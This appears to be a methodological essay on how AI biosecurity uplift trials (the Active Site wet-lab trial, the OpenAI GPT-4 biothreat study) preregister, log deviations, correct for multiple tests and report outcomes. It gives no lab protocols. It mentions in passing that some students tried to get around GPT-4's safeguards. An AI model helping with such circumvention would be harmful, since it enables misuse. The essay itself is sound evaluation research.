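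Active Site's statistician removed this option by using a public source of random numbers run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* explains that the service issues a new random string at regular intervals, for example once a minute. Each string has a time stamp and a digital signature, and all past strings remain public. Each also depends on those before it, so nobody can replace an old string unnoticed. NIST lists choosing the groups in clinical trials among the uses.

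Active Site registered the times of the beacon strings it would use, and the statistician fed those strings into a program that the team has published. If the registration came before those times, nobody could have known the strings when choosing the times. Anyone with the program and the original participant list can repeat the assignment and should get the same two arms. Someone could still have changed the assignment by reordering the list or adding a name after the strings appeared. A fingerprint of the list dated before then would show whether this happened. The beacon cannot show whether participants worked in their assigned arm.

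### What people expected before the results

After a result comes out, people tend to remember having expected it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial's outcome as a surprise to many experts. Readers can check this because a separate organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, collected predictions beforehand. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the predictions of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

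The median forecast was that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters gave 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the same ranking appeared in more than 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from the answers. The forecasts show that the null result contradicted what most informed people expected, but that does not mean the trial was right, since its tasks may have been harder than anyone realised.

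The forecasts would have been even more useful before Active Site fixed its sample size, but it approached the institute in August 2025, when the trial was already under way. With about 76 people per arm and the originally planned z-test, the trial would have had roughly 76% power if the overall median forecast had been right, and about 45% if the superforecasters had been right. Both are well below the 90% Active Site planned for. The team could have learned from an earlier survey that its assumptions were optimistic.

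Active Site also wanted to record in advance how different results would change people's views of the danger. The forecasters estimated the chance that in 2028 humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the internet arm succeeded.

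Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the real results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues provide something close to the last item in the sample registration, a statement of how much a given result should matter. However, theirs comes from outside forecasters and does not bind the team.

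### Registering a descriptive study

All of this assumes that a study exists to test a hypothesis. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects that assumption. Romero-Severson and colleagues reached that view through a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, five could use only the internet, and each person could try twice.

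Some of what the team learned was unexpected. While the team was preparing the pilot, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Hardly anyone would have registered a hypothesis about this, and a count of passes and fails would not have shown it. The team therefore argues that observations of how people use AI should count as much as the numerical results. It also argues that formal tests would be unreliable because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and because success is too hard to measure.

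The pilot nonetheless shows why a descriptive study needs a plan. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, the counts were four and three. Chemical analysis then confirmed the intended product for three people with AI and two without. The paper defines success as detection of the product, but its overall comparison counts people who completed the procedure. All three measures favour AI by one or two people, and a registered primary outcome would have settled which to emphasise. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes all three counts harder to interpret.

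A team can register a descriptive aim as easily as a hypothesis. *Measuring skill-based uplift* calls for an explicit description of the assumed attacker, several observers working independently, a clear standard for when they may intervene, and measures that depend little on their judgement. A team can write down and date all of these, along with the categories of mistake it will count and how it will choose conversations to quote.

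Registering the paper's rule of thumb for sample size would also let others check it before recruitment. The rule sets the size of the AI group at about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt, so 100 people if that probability is 1%. This is meant to catch uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But if an event has a 1% chance of happening to each person, there is only a 63% chance of seeing it among 100 people, and a 95% chance would require about 300.

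A team cannot predict every error a model will make, such as referring to a red button that does not exist, when it registers its plan. The team should still be able to report such discoveries, described separately as unplanned. If it has also registered a count of wrong instructions about equipment, it will have to report that count even when it is low, and readers can judge whether the memorable example was typical.

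## Recording changes to the plan

The Active Site team first changed its plan on the second day of the eight-week trial. Participants had to pass a pipetting test before starting the main tasks, and so few were passing that many might never have started them. Under the original plan, the trial could have ended up measuring pipetting instead of laboratory skills more broadly.

Long studies often run into problems, such as equipment that performs worse than expected, a task that turns out to be harder than the pilot suggested, or the release of a new model. If the team changes its plan and reports the change, readers can judge whether it was reasonable and whether it affected the result. Outcome switching, which the COMPare letters to medical journals criticized, prevents readers from making that judgment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that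 reports of uplift studies often say too little about deviations or omit them.

### What a deviation log should contain

A deviation log is a table with a dated row for each difference between the registered plan and what the team did. Each row gives the planned and actual versions in full, because a reader can't tell from "we adjusted the threshold" how far it moved. The date should show whether the change came before, during or after data collection, or after unblinding.

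The log should also give the name, or at least the role, of the person who decided on the change. A statistician who has seen only code numbers has less opportunity to favour an arm than a laboratory manager who watches participants every day. Another field records what that person knew about the data and, as a separate answer, what they knew about who was in which arm, because a team can know how many people have succeeded without knowing which of them had AI.

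The last field, which gives the result with and without the change, is the most useful. If the two results agree, readers have much less reason to worry about why the team made the change. If they disagree, readers know the conclusion depends on a decision made partway through the study.

The team should write each entry when it makes the decision, since a log written a year later depends on memory. Some registries keep part of the record automatically. For example, the history page for an unrelated trial in the AEA RCT Registry (2025) shows that researchers added a public analysis plan in December 2025, almost two years after the previous update, and removed one of the investigators. The page doesn't include the reasons for these changes.

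### The changes in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues disclose five important changes in different parts of their methods section. The table lists them in one log, without a column for who decided on each change because the paper does not report this. An outside ethics board approved all amendments to the protocol, so dated records should exist outside the team. But ethics boards mainly consider risks to participants, so their approval is weak evidence that a change did not bias the result.

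| Planned | Done | When | What the team could know | Result under both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a pipetting test before the main tasks | Easier milestone added; anyone still short of it on day 10 could move on | Day 2 | Few people were passing | Nobody can calculate the old version |
| At least 5 micrograms of DNA per plasmid | At least 1 microgram | Before the first sample | No results for this task | New version only |
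| At least 1e11 virus copies per millilitre | At least 2e10 | After the study, before unblinding | Total successes, but not by arm | New version only |
| One-sided z-test | One-sided Fisher's exact test | Before unblinding | Few successes overall | New version only, but readers can calculate the old one |
| Models available on 26 June | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added | 7 and 18 August | Release dates set by the developers | Nobody can separate them |

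The pipetting change came early and had a good reason. About a fifth of the participants never passed the original test, so the old rule could have kept them out of the core tasks. The AI arm passed faster, in a median of about two days compared with three for the internet arm. The easier milestone therefore probably helped the internet arm slightly more, which would make uplift on later tasks harder to detect. Nobody can recalculate the result under the old rule, because the change affected what participants did next as well as how the team scored them.

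The change to the plasmid threshold is the least worrying. Participants had to assemble two plasmids, which are small rings of DNA. Before anyone had submitted a sample, the team lowered the required yield from 5 micrograms to 1 because of the purification kit's capacity. Hong and colleagues mention the cut only for the intermediate milestone, but full success also requires 1 microgram, so that threshold was presumably lowered too. If the kit could not produce 5 micrograms, everyone in both arms would have failed under the old threshold, guaranteeing a null result.

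The low number of successes prompted the switch to Fisher's exact test, which is generally more conservative than the z-test and so made uplift harder to detect. The switch made no practical difference for the primary outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the core tasks, giving a p-value of about 0.64 with the z-test and 0.76 with Fisher's.

The switch from the z-test to Fisher's test may have made a difference for cell culture, a secondary outcome at which 53 people with AI and 42 without it succeeded. Fisher's test gives the published p-value of 0.059, just short of significance. The ordinary z-test gives 0.042, though the continuity correction that some software adds brings it back to 0.059. The reason for the switch doesn't apply here, since more than 60% of participants succeeded at cell culture. Using one test for every outcome is still reasonable,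 and a blinded team could not have known that the choice would matter. But readers could have seen the difference if a log had included both results.

Hong and colleagues also disclose two smaller departures. They aimed for 160 participants and enrolled 153, still above the 150 they had calculated they needed. They added analyses of how heavily people used AI and YouTube, and identified these as additions to the analysis plan.

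### The virus threshold

The change to the virus-production threshold needs the most care. After participants had finished, the team cut the required amount of virus to a fifth of the original. Virus production was one of the three core tasks, so the change also affected the primary outcome.

The team was still blinded, but it evidently knew some of the totals, because it had switched tests in response to them. So it could have seen how many successes each possible threshold would produce.

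Because the team could not see which arm each participant was in, choosing a threshold in this way would not make a false positive more likely than the test allows. It could still affect the chance of missing real uplift, since a team that wanted a null result could choose a threshold that almost nobody reached. Active Site moved its threshold in the other direction, which generally gives a study more power.

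The stated reason is also plausible. The team had given participants only small volumes of plasmid, so it set the new threshold to match what its own staff could achieve. A target that trained staff cannot reach with the same materials would be a poor test of novices. However, Hong and colleagues give neither the date nor the results of the staff tests. The explanation would be stronger if the staff ran those tests before anyone saw the participants' measurements.

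The paper does not report results under the old threshold, but the published counts limit what they could have been. Anyone who reached the old threshold must also have reached the new one, so the old threshold would give at most four successes with AI and five without it. The best possible result for AI would be four successes against none, for which Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.062. If the team used this test, changing the threshold cannot have removed a significant result on the primary outcome.

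That last condition matters because the team also changed the test. With the old threshold and the ordinary z-test, four successes in the AI arm and none in the internet arm would give a p-value of 0.022, and three against none would give 0.041. Either result would have counted as significant uplift. Either would also require all five successful people in the internet arm to have fallen between the two thresholds, and at least three of the four in the AI arm to have cleared the old, higher one. This is unlikely, and the z-test is unreliable with so few successes, but the team could rule it out by publishing the number of people in each arm who met the old threshold.

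Readers can conclude much less from the published counts about virus production on its own. Under the new threshold, 14 people with AI and nine without it succeeded, which was not a significant difference. Under the old threshold, the difference could have been smaller or larger, and even five successes in one group and none in the other would have been significant (p = 0.03).

Ten people in each arm reached the intermediate milestone for virus production, which used a different measurement. At least four people in the AI arm must therefore have met the standard for full success without reaching this supposedly easier milestone. The lower threshold may have let more people pass in the AI arm than in the internet arm, which would have made AI look slightly more helpful at this task, although the difference is small enough to be chance.

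The change also affects how to read the success rates themselves. The published rates for the core tasks are upper limits on what they would have been under the old threshold. This matters to a policymaker who cares less about the gap between the arms than about how many novices can complete the work.

Active Site's public summary of the trial does not mention that any threshold changed. It describes the success criteria as "pre-specified" and notes that the ethics board approved all amendments. The team did set the virus threshold before unblinding, but most readers would take "pre-specified" to mean specified before the trial, a misunderstanding that one more sentence would have prevented.

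### When the AI system changes

A new model changes the treatment, unlike a new threshold, which changes how a team measures performance. In the Active Site trial, people in the AI arm could use GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so nobody can attribute the result to any one model.

This was arguably not a deviation, because the definition of the AI arm allowed for new models. Part of that definition is in the future tense, which suggests that the team copied it from a protocol written before the trial.

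*Principles and Guidelines* treats a model update during a study as a threat to internal validity, meaning confidence that the AI system caused the observed difference. The threat was narrower here because both arms ran at the same time. The comparison between them remained fair after GPT-5 arrived, but it became less clear which AI system had produced any difference. If the team had tested the internet arm in June and the AI arm in August, the comparison itself would have been in doubt.

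The most direct solution is to freeze the model version, as *Principles and Guidelines* advises. The result then applies to a known system, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to release a particular model. However, the model may be out of date by publication, and a real attacker could switch to a better one. Freezing also requires the developer's cooperation. A team using an ordinary consumer chatbot may not know when the company changes the model or its hidden instructions, because the product's name can stay the same.

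A team can instead allow updates and log them. This gives a better picture of what people could do with the AI available at the time, but the result is harder to compare with later studies. The log should record each version, the date it became available, its settings and how much people used it. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that CONSORT-AI, which extends the medical reporting checklist to trials of AI systems, already covers versions and update policies. In the Active Site trial, OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the text that the AI arm generated, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. No single company's models dominated, but readers would also need the share for each version to judge the effect of an update.

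Records of changes also need exact dates. Hong and colleagues write that GPT-5 became available on 7 August, but a figure caption puts its introduction in week 5. The trial began on 26 June, so 7 August was the first day of week 7. The date in the text is almost certainly correct, because GPT-5 was released that day. A dated log would have made the mistake easy to catch.

The team could also analyse the periods before and after an update separately. This works best when people complete many short tasks, since each answer clearly belongs to one period. It would work poorly for the Active Site trial, where someone might have finished cell culture with o3 and produced virus with GPT-5. Participants also had weeks of practice by August, and the tasks opened at different times. The RNA task opened in session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions, whereas most people had passed the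 pipetting test long before GPT-5 arrived. A before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the effect of the model with the effects of practice and the task.

Zhang's study of computer-based biology problems was better suited to this kind of analysis. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and the team made it available to participants. For most of the benchmarks, participants worked on whichever benchmark had the fewest completed tasks, so that a change during the study would not mainly affect one of them. Participants also alternated between working with and without AI, so both conditions had data from before and after the release.

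The paper reports that 11% of participants used Opus 4 and that this had no significant effect on the results. If the percentage refers to all 57 participants, that is about six people, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The finding supports the claim that the new model did not drive the overall result, but it is weak evidence about whether Opus 4 was more useful than the older models.

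The team also stopped collecting data early for Humanity's Last Exam, after a few participants found questions from it and another public benchmark, LAB-Bench, online. It continued with LAB-Bench because few of its questions had turned up. The people collecting the data did not receive the study's results until the end, which makes it less likely that they stopped because they disliked the scores. But Humanity's Last Exam was the benchmark where novices with AI most clearly beat the AI models working alone. Some of that advantage might have come from answers found online, so a log entry should give the scores with and without the affected questions.

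A future team with enough participants could give each new model to a randomly chosen half of the AI arm. Everyone in the arm would have had the same amount of practice, so comparing the halves would isolate the effect of the new model. With an arm the size of Active Site's, each half would have fewer than 40 people, enough to detect only a large difference.

### Changes after publication

A study's results can also change after publication, when other researchers and perhaps a developer's safety team have already used them. Preprint servers number and date each version and keep the old ones available, so anyone can compare them. But they don't usually require authors to explain what changed, and a reader is unlikely to notice one altered number in a 30-page paper. Authors could list every changed result in a short note at the top of each new version and say whether the conclusions still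 hold.

Some differences between versions of a paper are not evidence that the results changed. For example, the preprint by Zhang has 19 authors, while the same study's listing for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has 17 authors and a longer title ending in "A Multi-Benchmark Assessment".

Journals usually publish a correction as a separate notice linked to the original article. The notice should give both the old and new numbers and explain the error. For an uplift study, the team should also contact any developer or government body known to have relied on the old number, since people who have already made a release decision have little reason to reread the paper.

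A team can also add to the record without changing the paper. Researchers in another unrelated trial posted a document to the AEA RCT Registry (2026) with the planned analyses that their paper had left out. An uplift team could do the same with results under an old threshold or test.

Company posts and other web pages are the weakest part of the record because their owners can edit them without leaving any sign. Developers can fix this with a dated list of changes at the bottom of the page and links to earlier versions. Until they do this routinely, anyone who cites such a page should save a copy, preferably in a public web archive, so that others can check what it said when it was cited.

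Two accounts of the same study can seem inconsistent even if nothing was edited. Active Site's summary says that the AI arm did better at 16 of 17 steps, while Hong and colleagues report 21 of 22. The two figures may cover different tasks, since the paper lists 17 steps for the three core tasks and five more for the RNA task. A note saying which steps each figure covers would have saved readers from having to work this out.

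## Deciding how many tests count

The number of tests a team corrects for can reverse its conclusion, even if the team keeps a complete log of its changes. Critics disputed this choice in early 2024, after OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that people with GPT-4 scored higher on research tasks about biological threats, but not significantly higher. The paper reported in a footnote that one version of the difference would have been significant without the correction. The study is now outdated as evidence about AI risk, because much stronger models, including those in the Active Site trial, have replaced GPT-4. But any team that measures more than one thing still has to decide how many tests to correct for.

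### The GPT-4 study

OpenAI recruited 50 experts with biology PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of the experts and half of the students, chosen at random, used GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest used only the internet. This made four groups of 25. Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a session of up to five hours. OpenAI has withheld the tasks and scoring rubrics. The study tested whether people could find information and involved no laboratory work.

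The experts with AI used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the standard version, and some spent much of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The two groups therefore differed in the treatment they received as well as in their expertise.

The study used five measures. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the necessary details) and innovation. The other two measures were the time taken and how difficult participants found the task. The graders did not know who had used AI. A participant who missed an early step got no accuracy credit for later ones. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as someone who got everything wrong. This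 scoring probably adds noise, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, averaged over the five tasks. For students the gain was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty. It reported that no difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction, and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. According to a footnote, "this difference" would have been significant if the team had assessed only total accuracy and so made no correction.

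Some of the coverage went further than OpenAI did. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a news summary, reported that the model posed "negligible additional risk". The study could not support that claim because, as OpenAI said, it could detect only very large effects with 25 people per cell.

### How the count sets the threshold

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. A threshold of 0.05 for one test becomes 0.005 for ten tests and 0.001 for fifty.

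OpenAI does not state how many tests it corrected for. It describes running a t-test, the standard comparison of two averages, for each measure, task and group. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, which would put the significance threshold at 0.001. If only the ten accuracy tests count, the threshold would be 0.005. OpenAI also compared how many people reached a high accuracy score on each task, and it discusses four possible pass marks (7, 8, 9 and 10). Those comparisons could add 40 more tests to the 50, which would lower the threshold to about 0.0006. The report mentions no preregistration and names no primary outcome, so readers cannot check the number against an earlier document.

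Without correction, 50 independent tests of a model that had no effect would have about a 92% chance of producing at least one false positive. Bonferroni keeps that chance at or below 5%, however the tests are related, but it is stricter than necessary when tests overlap. If all 50 tests measured the same thing, the chance of a false positive with Bonferroni would be only 0.1%. The tests in this study overlapped because the same people did all five tasks and graders scored accuracy and completeness from the same answers.

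A stricter threshold reduces statistical power. The table gives approximate figures for one comparison of 25 people with AI and 25 without, using a one-sided t-test. Effects are in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people's scores vary.

| Tests corrected for | Threshold | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.7 standard deviations | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
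| 1 | 0.05 | 79% | 0.7 standard deviations |
| 10 | 0.005 | 43% | 1.0 standard deviations |
| 50 | 0.001 | 23% | 1.2 standard deviations |

A gain of 0.7 standard deviations is large compared with those in most research on people, but a study of this size would miss it about three times out of four if it corrected for 50 tests.

Besides having a looser threshold than the separate tasks, the total averages out some of the luck in each. If AI helps equally on all five tasks and scores on any two have a correlation of 0.3, the effect on the total is about 1.5 times as large, in standard deviations, as the effect on a single task. The total can therefore be significant when no single task is, even if the single-task results aren't corrected for multiple testing.

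It is also unclear which difference the footnote refers to. A news report quoted in *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* took it to mean that GPT-4 gave all participants a significant advantage. That is unlikely to be true of the students alone. With 25 people per arm, their gain of 0.25 points would be significant only if the standard deviation of their average scores were below about half a point on a ten-point scale. The experts' gain of 0.88 points would be significant with a standard deviation below about 1.9 points. The footnote probably refers to the experts, or to both groups combined. OpenAI has released data that could settle this, but its text gives no p-value for total accuracy.

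The footnote's claim of significance also depends on OpenAI's use of one-sided tests. If the one-sided p-value for total accuracy was between 0.025 and 0.05, a two-sided test would not have been significant at the 0.05 level, with or without a correction.

A one-sided test is a sensible choice for a study meant to warn of danger. In the table's example, switching to a two-sided test at 5% would reduce power from 79% to 68%.

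### Marcus's critique

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that the company had used the wrong analysis and so understated the risk. He guessed that this was a mistake and not deliberate.

He mainly argues that the study needs only one test because it existed to answer one obvious question, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for studies in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one comes out significant.

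This is a strong argument if total accuracy was the intended outcome, and there is some evidence that it was. The company's headline finding is about accuracy, and accuracy comes first in its list of measures. But the report sets out five measures, and accuracy looks like the obvious one partly because readers now know that it went up. If GPT-4 had made people much faster but no more accurate, a critic could have argued just as easily that speed was the intended outcome, since an attacker could plausibly benefit from saving time.

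Even if accuracy was the intended measure, Marcus still has to decide whether to test experts and students separately or together. Testing them separately makes two tests, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.025. Combining them makes one test, but it mixes results from a model that refused dangerous questions with results from one that didn't. Either choice is defensible, and both are far less strict than correcting for 50 tests. On balance, he is right that correcting for 50 tests was a poor way to answer the study's main question, although he can't show that his preferred test was the planned one.

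His second, simpler argument is that more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached the 8-out-of-10 pass mark on each of the five tasks. The chance of five coins all landing tails is 1 in 32, or about 3%, so he argues that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

The coins in this argument are independent, but the same 50 experts did every task. If chance put slightly stronger experts in the AI arm, that arm would tend to do better on all five tasks. If the differences between the arms on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that all five tasks favour AI when it has no effect is one in six.

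Marcus also chose the expert group after seeing the results. This matters less because a colleague he quotes counted nine out of ten accuracy comparisons favouring AI across both groups. If AI had no effect and all ten comparisons were independent, the chance of at least nine favouring AI would be about 1%. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, it would be about 8%. The pattern is mildly suggestive, but it doesn't justify the colleague's prediction that a combined test would show a "massively significant" effect, because counting directions doesn't measure the size of the differences.

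The third argument concerns a single task, on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the pass mark, compared with one of the 25 without it. Marcus says the experts with AI were four times more likely to succeed, and finds it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the press mentioned this. The ratio is correct, but it rests on a difference of three people. A one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.17, and Barnard's exact test, which OpenAI used for these counts, gives about 0.12. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33, so the data are compatible with anything from AI halving the success rate to AI multiplying it many times over. The comparison was also one of ten at that pass mark. The result is a reason to run a larger study, as Marcus goes on to recommend.

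Both arguments use the pass mark, although Marcus objects elsewhere in the same piece that the mark is arbitrary and that pass marks throw away information. He is right. With a pass mark of 8, improving from 7 to 8 counts, but improving from 3 to 7 does not.

Marcus also complains that the company reported neither its p-value nor the test it used. The current page names Barnard's exact tests in its main results, and one-sided t-tests and Mann-Whitney tests (which compare ranks instead of averages) in an appendix. It is unclear from either text whether he missed these passages or they were added later. His complaint about the missing p-value still holds for total accuracy, the disputed result.

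Finally, he points out that a non-significant result cannot prove that there is no effect, and that 25 people per cell is very few. This argument is his hardest to dispute, and it holds whether or not the Bonferroni correction was appropriate. Walsh reached a similar conclusion, noting that the same difference could have been significant with many more participants. He also wrote that the results would have been significant without the correction, but the footnote covers only total accuracy.

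### Which mistake costs more

OpenAI itself raised much the same worry. It described the study as a possible "tripwire", a test that should warn when a model becomes dangerous. The company wrote that most statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, but that false negatives may be far worse here because a tripwire that fails to go off is useless.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give people a gain of 0.7 standard deviations or no gain, and that missing a real gain does ten times as much damage as a false alarm. By a rough calculation, the expected damage for a single test with 25 people per arm is about three and a half times as high at a significance threshold of 0.001 as at 0.05. The stricter threshold prevents nearly all false alarms but raises the chance of missing a real gain from 21% to 77%.

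This is an argument against correcting a single important test as if it were one of 50, but it doesn't justify running all 50 at the 5% level. People would soon ignore a tripwire that had a 92% chance of going off for a harmless model, and each false alarm could lead a developer to block legitimate biologists or delay a useful product. Holm's method, a common and slightly more powerful alternative to Bonferroni, wouldn't have helped either. It gives the same protection and relaxes the threshold after each significant result, but its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's, and none of the differences passed it.

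More participants would reduce both kinds of mistake. Cost is the usual obstacle in most fields, and the company mentioned it. But it also limited the study to 100 people because each participant learns something about how to create biological threats, and it expected to repeat the study for later models. A team in this position can't recruit enough people to make the choice of threshold unimportant.

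### Two proposals from 2026

Two proposals published in 2026 appear to conflict. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of harmful uplift should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They keep the significance threshold at 0.05 but favour lenient corrections for multiple tests, because they think Bonferroni can hide real risks. They recommend reporting both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals, and designing studies with at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern.

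*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young, researchers have many choices to make, and early false positives would set bad precedents. It also recommends describing evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of just significant or not. It allows looser thresholds for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

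The proposals differ partly because they cover different kinds of study. *Principles and Guidelines* covers trials of AI in any field, including trials of AI's effect on office workers' productivity, where a company may be tempted to overclaim. Vaccaro and colleagues deal only with misuse, where an overconfident null result is at least as worrying as an exaggerated effect.

Suppose that the experts' gain of 0.88 points had a one-sided p-value of 0.02, an invented figure that is consistent with the footnote. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 1.72 points. The table shows the conclusion under each rule.

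| Rule | What the report would give | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One test, threshold 0.05 | p = 0.02 | Significant uplift |
| Bonferroni, two groups | Corrected p = 0.04 | Significant uplift |
| Bonferroni, ten tests | Corrected p = 0.20 | Not significant |
| Bonferroni, 50 tests | Corrected p = 1.00 | Not significant |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Raw p = 0.02 and the corrected p, with effect size and interval | Possible uplift that the correction should not hide |
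| *Principles and Guidelines* | p = 0.02, with effect size and interval | Suggestive, but short of the standard for a novel claim |

The last two rows are more similar than they look. Readers of either report would see the same gain, interval and raw p-value, and could use them to disagree with the verdict. The footnote gave readers much less. Both proposals also require the team to preregister its plan, and both use equivalence tests for null results. In this example, the data could not rule out a gain of 1.5 points, so a claim that GPT-4 was safe would fail if a gain of that size mattered.

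Each proposal has a gap. Vaccaro and colleagues don't define a lenient correction, so a team could decide how lenient to be after seeing its results. Their example of an effect large enough for concern is an AI arm that performs at least five times as well as the comparison arm. On a ten-point scale, that is possible only if the comparison arm averages 2 or less, so almost any model could pass a test with that limit. Their table of published studies gives the GPT-4 study's ratio as 1.15, "not significant", but omits the uncorrected result that they say reports should include.

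*Principles and Guidelines* does not specify whether its 0.005 threshold applies to one-sided or two-sided p-values. A one-sided value of 0.004 is usually a two-sided value of 0.008, so the same result could pass or fail. The strict threshold also helps a developer that wants a null result, unless null claims must meet their own standard. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers only to consider equivalence tests for this purpose. It also says that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research.

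The two proposals lead to almost the same sample size. For a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, at the upper end of the range that *Principles and Guidelines* suggests for planning, a two-sided test with a threshold of 0.05 and 95% power requires about 164 people per arm. A threshold of 0.005 with the conventional 80% power requires about 168. Two teams could therefore run practically the same trial, with one accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, and the other accepting 0.5% and 20%. Meeting both the stricter threshold and the higher power would require about 250 people per arm, compared with 25 in the GPT-4 study.

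### Naming one outcome in advance

Most of the dispute over the GPT-4 study would disappear if the company had registered a single primary outcome. It might have chosen average accuracy over the five tasks, among experts only, with a one-sided t-test at 5%. That test would need no correction, so the company could not have corrected it for 50 other tests, and Marcus could not have accused the company of burying the result. Those 50 comparisons could still appear as secondary outcomes, corrected only for one another.

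*Principles and Guidelines* requires researchers to specify one primary outcome, or a composite with weights they justify in advance, and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Marcus suggested a similar approach in 2024, calling for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test. Researchers could preregister even plans that must stay secret. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes run a registry with restricted access, where independent reviewers would check a plan before data collection began.

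Even if a study tests only one outcome, the team still has to choose a significance threshold, such as 0.05 or 0.005. It can do so in advance, based on the decision the study will inform. A developer deciding whether to investigate a model further can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government deciding whether to ban one.

A single average can also hide the effect that matters most. If GPT-4 had raised accuracy by two points on one task and done nothing on the other four, the average would have risen by only 0.4 points. Those two points could be decisive for an attacker stuck at that stage. To look for such effects, a team can divide its 5% significance level in advance, for example by testing the average at 0.04 and each of the five tasks at 0.002. The total chance of a false positive stays at or below 5%, and the test of the average loses very little power. Alternatively, the team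 could test the average first and, only if it is significant, test one task named in advance, with each test at the full 5%. That approach would suit a general improvement better than one confined to a single task, because the team would have to stop if the average was not significant.

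## Reporting every outcome and its statistics

Naming a primary outcome shows readers which result matters most, but the team still has to report the others. The simplest way is a single table with a row for every registered outcome, whatever the result.

### What the table should contain

Each row should define the outcome, including the pass mark, and state whether the team planned the analysis. It should then name the analysis set and give the number of successes and participants in each arm. With these counts, readers can recalculate almost everything else in the row.

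The row should give the effect as both an absolute difference in percentage points and a risk ratio, each with a 95% interval. It should end with the exact p-value and whether the test was one-sided. "Not significant" could mean p = 0.059 or p = 0.94, which most readers would treat very differently.

The table below reports every outcome of the Active Site trial and its statistics. Hong and colleagues publish the differences, ratios, intervals and p-values, and the counts for individual tasks can be calculated from those figures and the published percentages. Success means meeting the full standard for a task, including the virus threshold that the team lowered before unblinding. All p-values are one-sided.

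| Outcome | Status | Analysis set | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Primary | Everyone | 4/77 (5.2%) | 5/76 (6.6%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | Secondary | Everyone | 53/77 (68.8%) | 42/76 (55.3%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
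| DNA assembly | Secondary | Everyone | 12/77 (15.6%) | 14/76 (18.4%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | Secondary | Everyone | 14/77 (18.2%) | 9/76 (11.8%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | Secondary | Everyone | 8/77 (10.4%) | 5/76 (6.6%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| Pipetting | Warm-up | Everyone | 63/77 (81.8%) | 59/76 (77.6%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
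| All three core tasks | Supporting | Per-protocol | 4/64 (6.3%) | 5/64 (7.8%) | −1.6 (−11.5 to 8.2) | 0.80 (0.24 to 2.64) | 0.754 |
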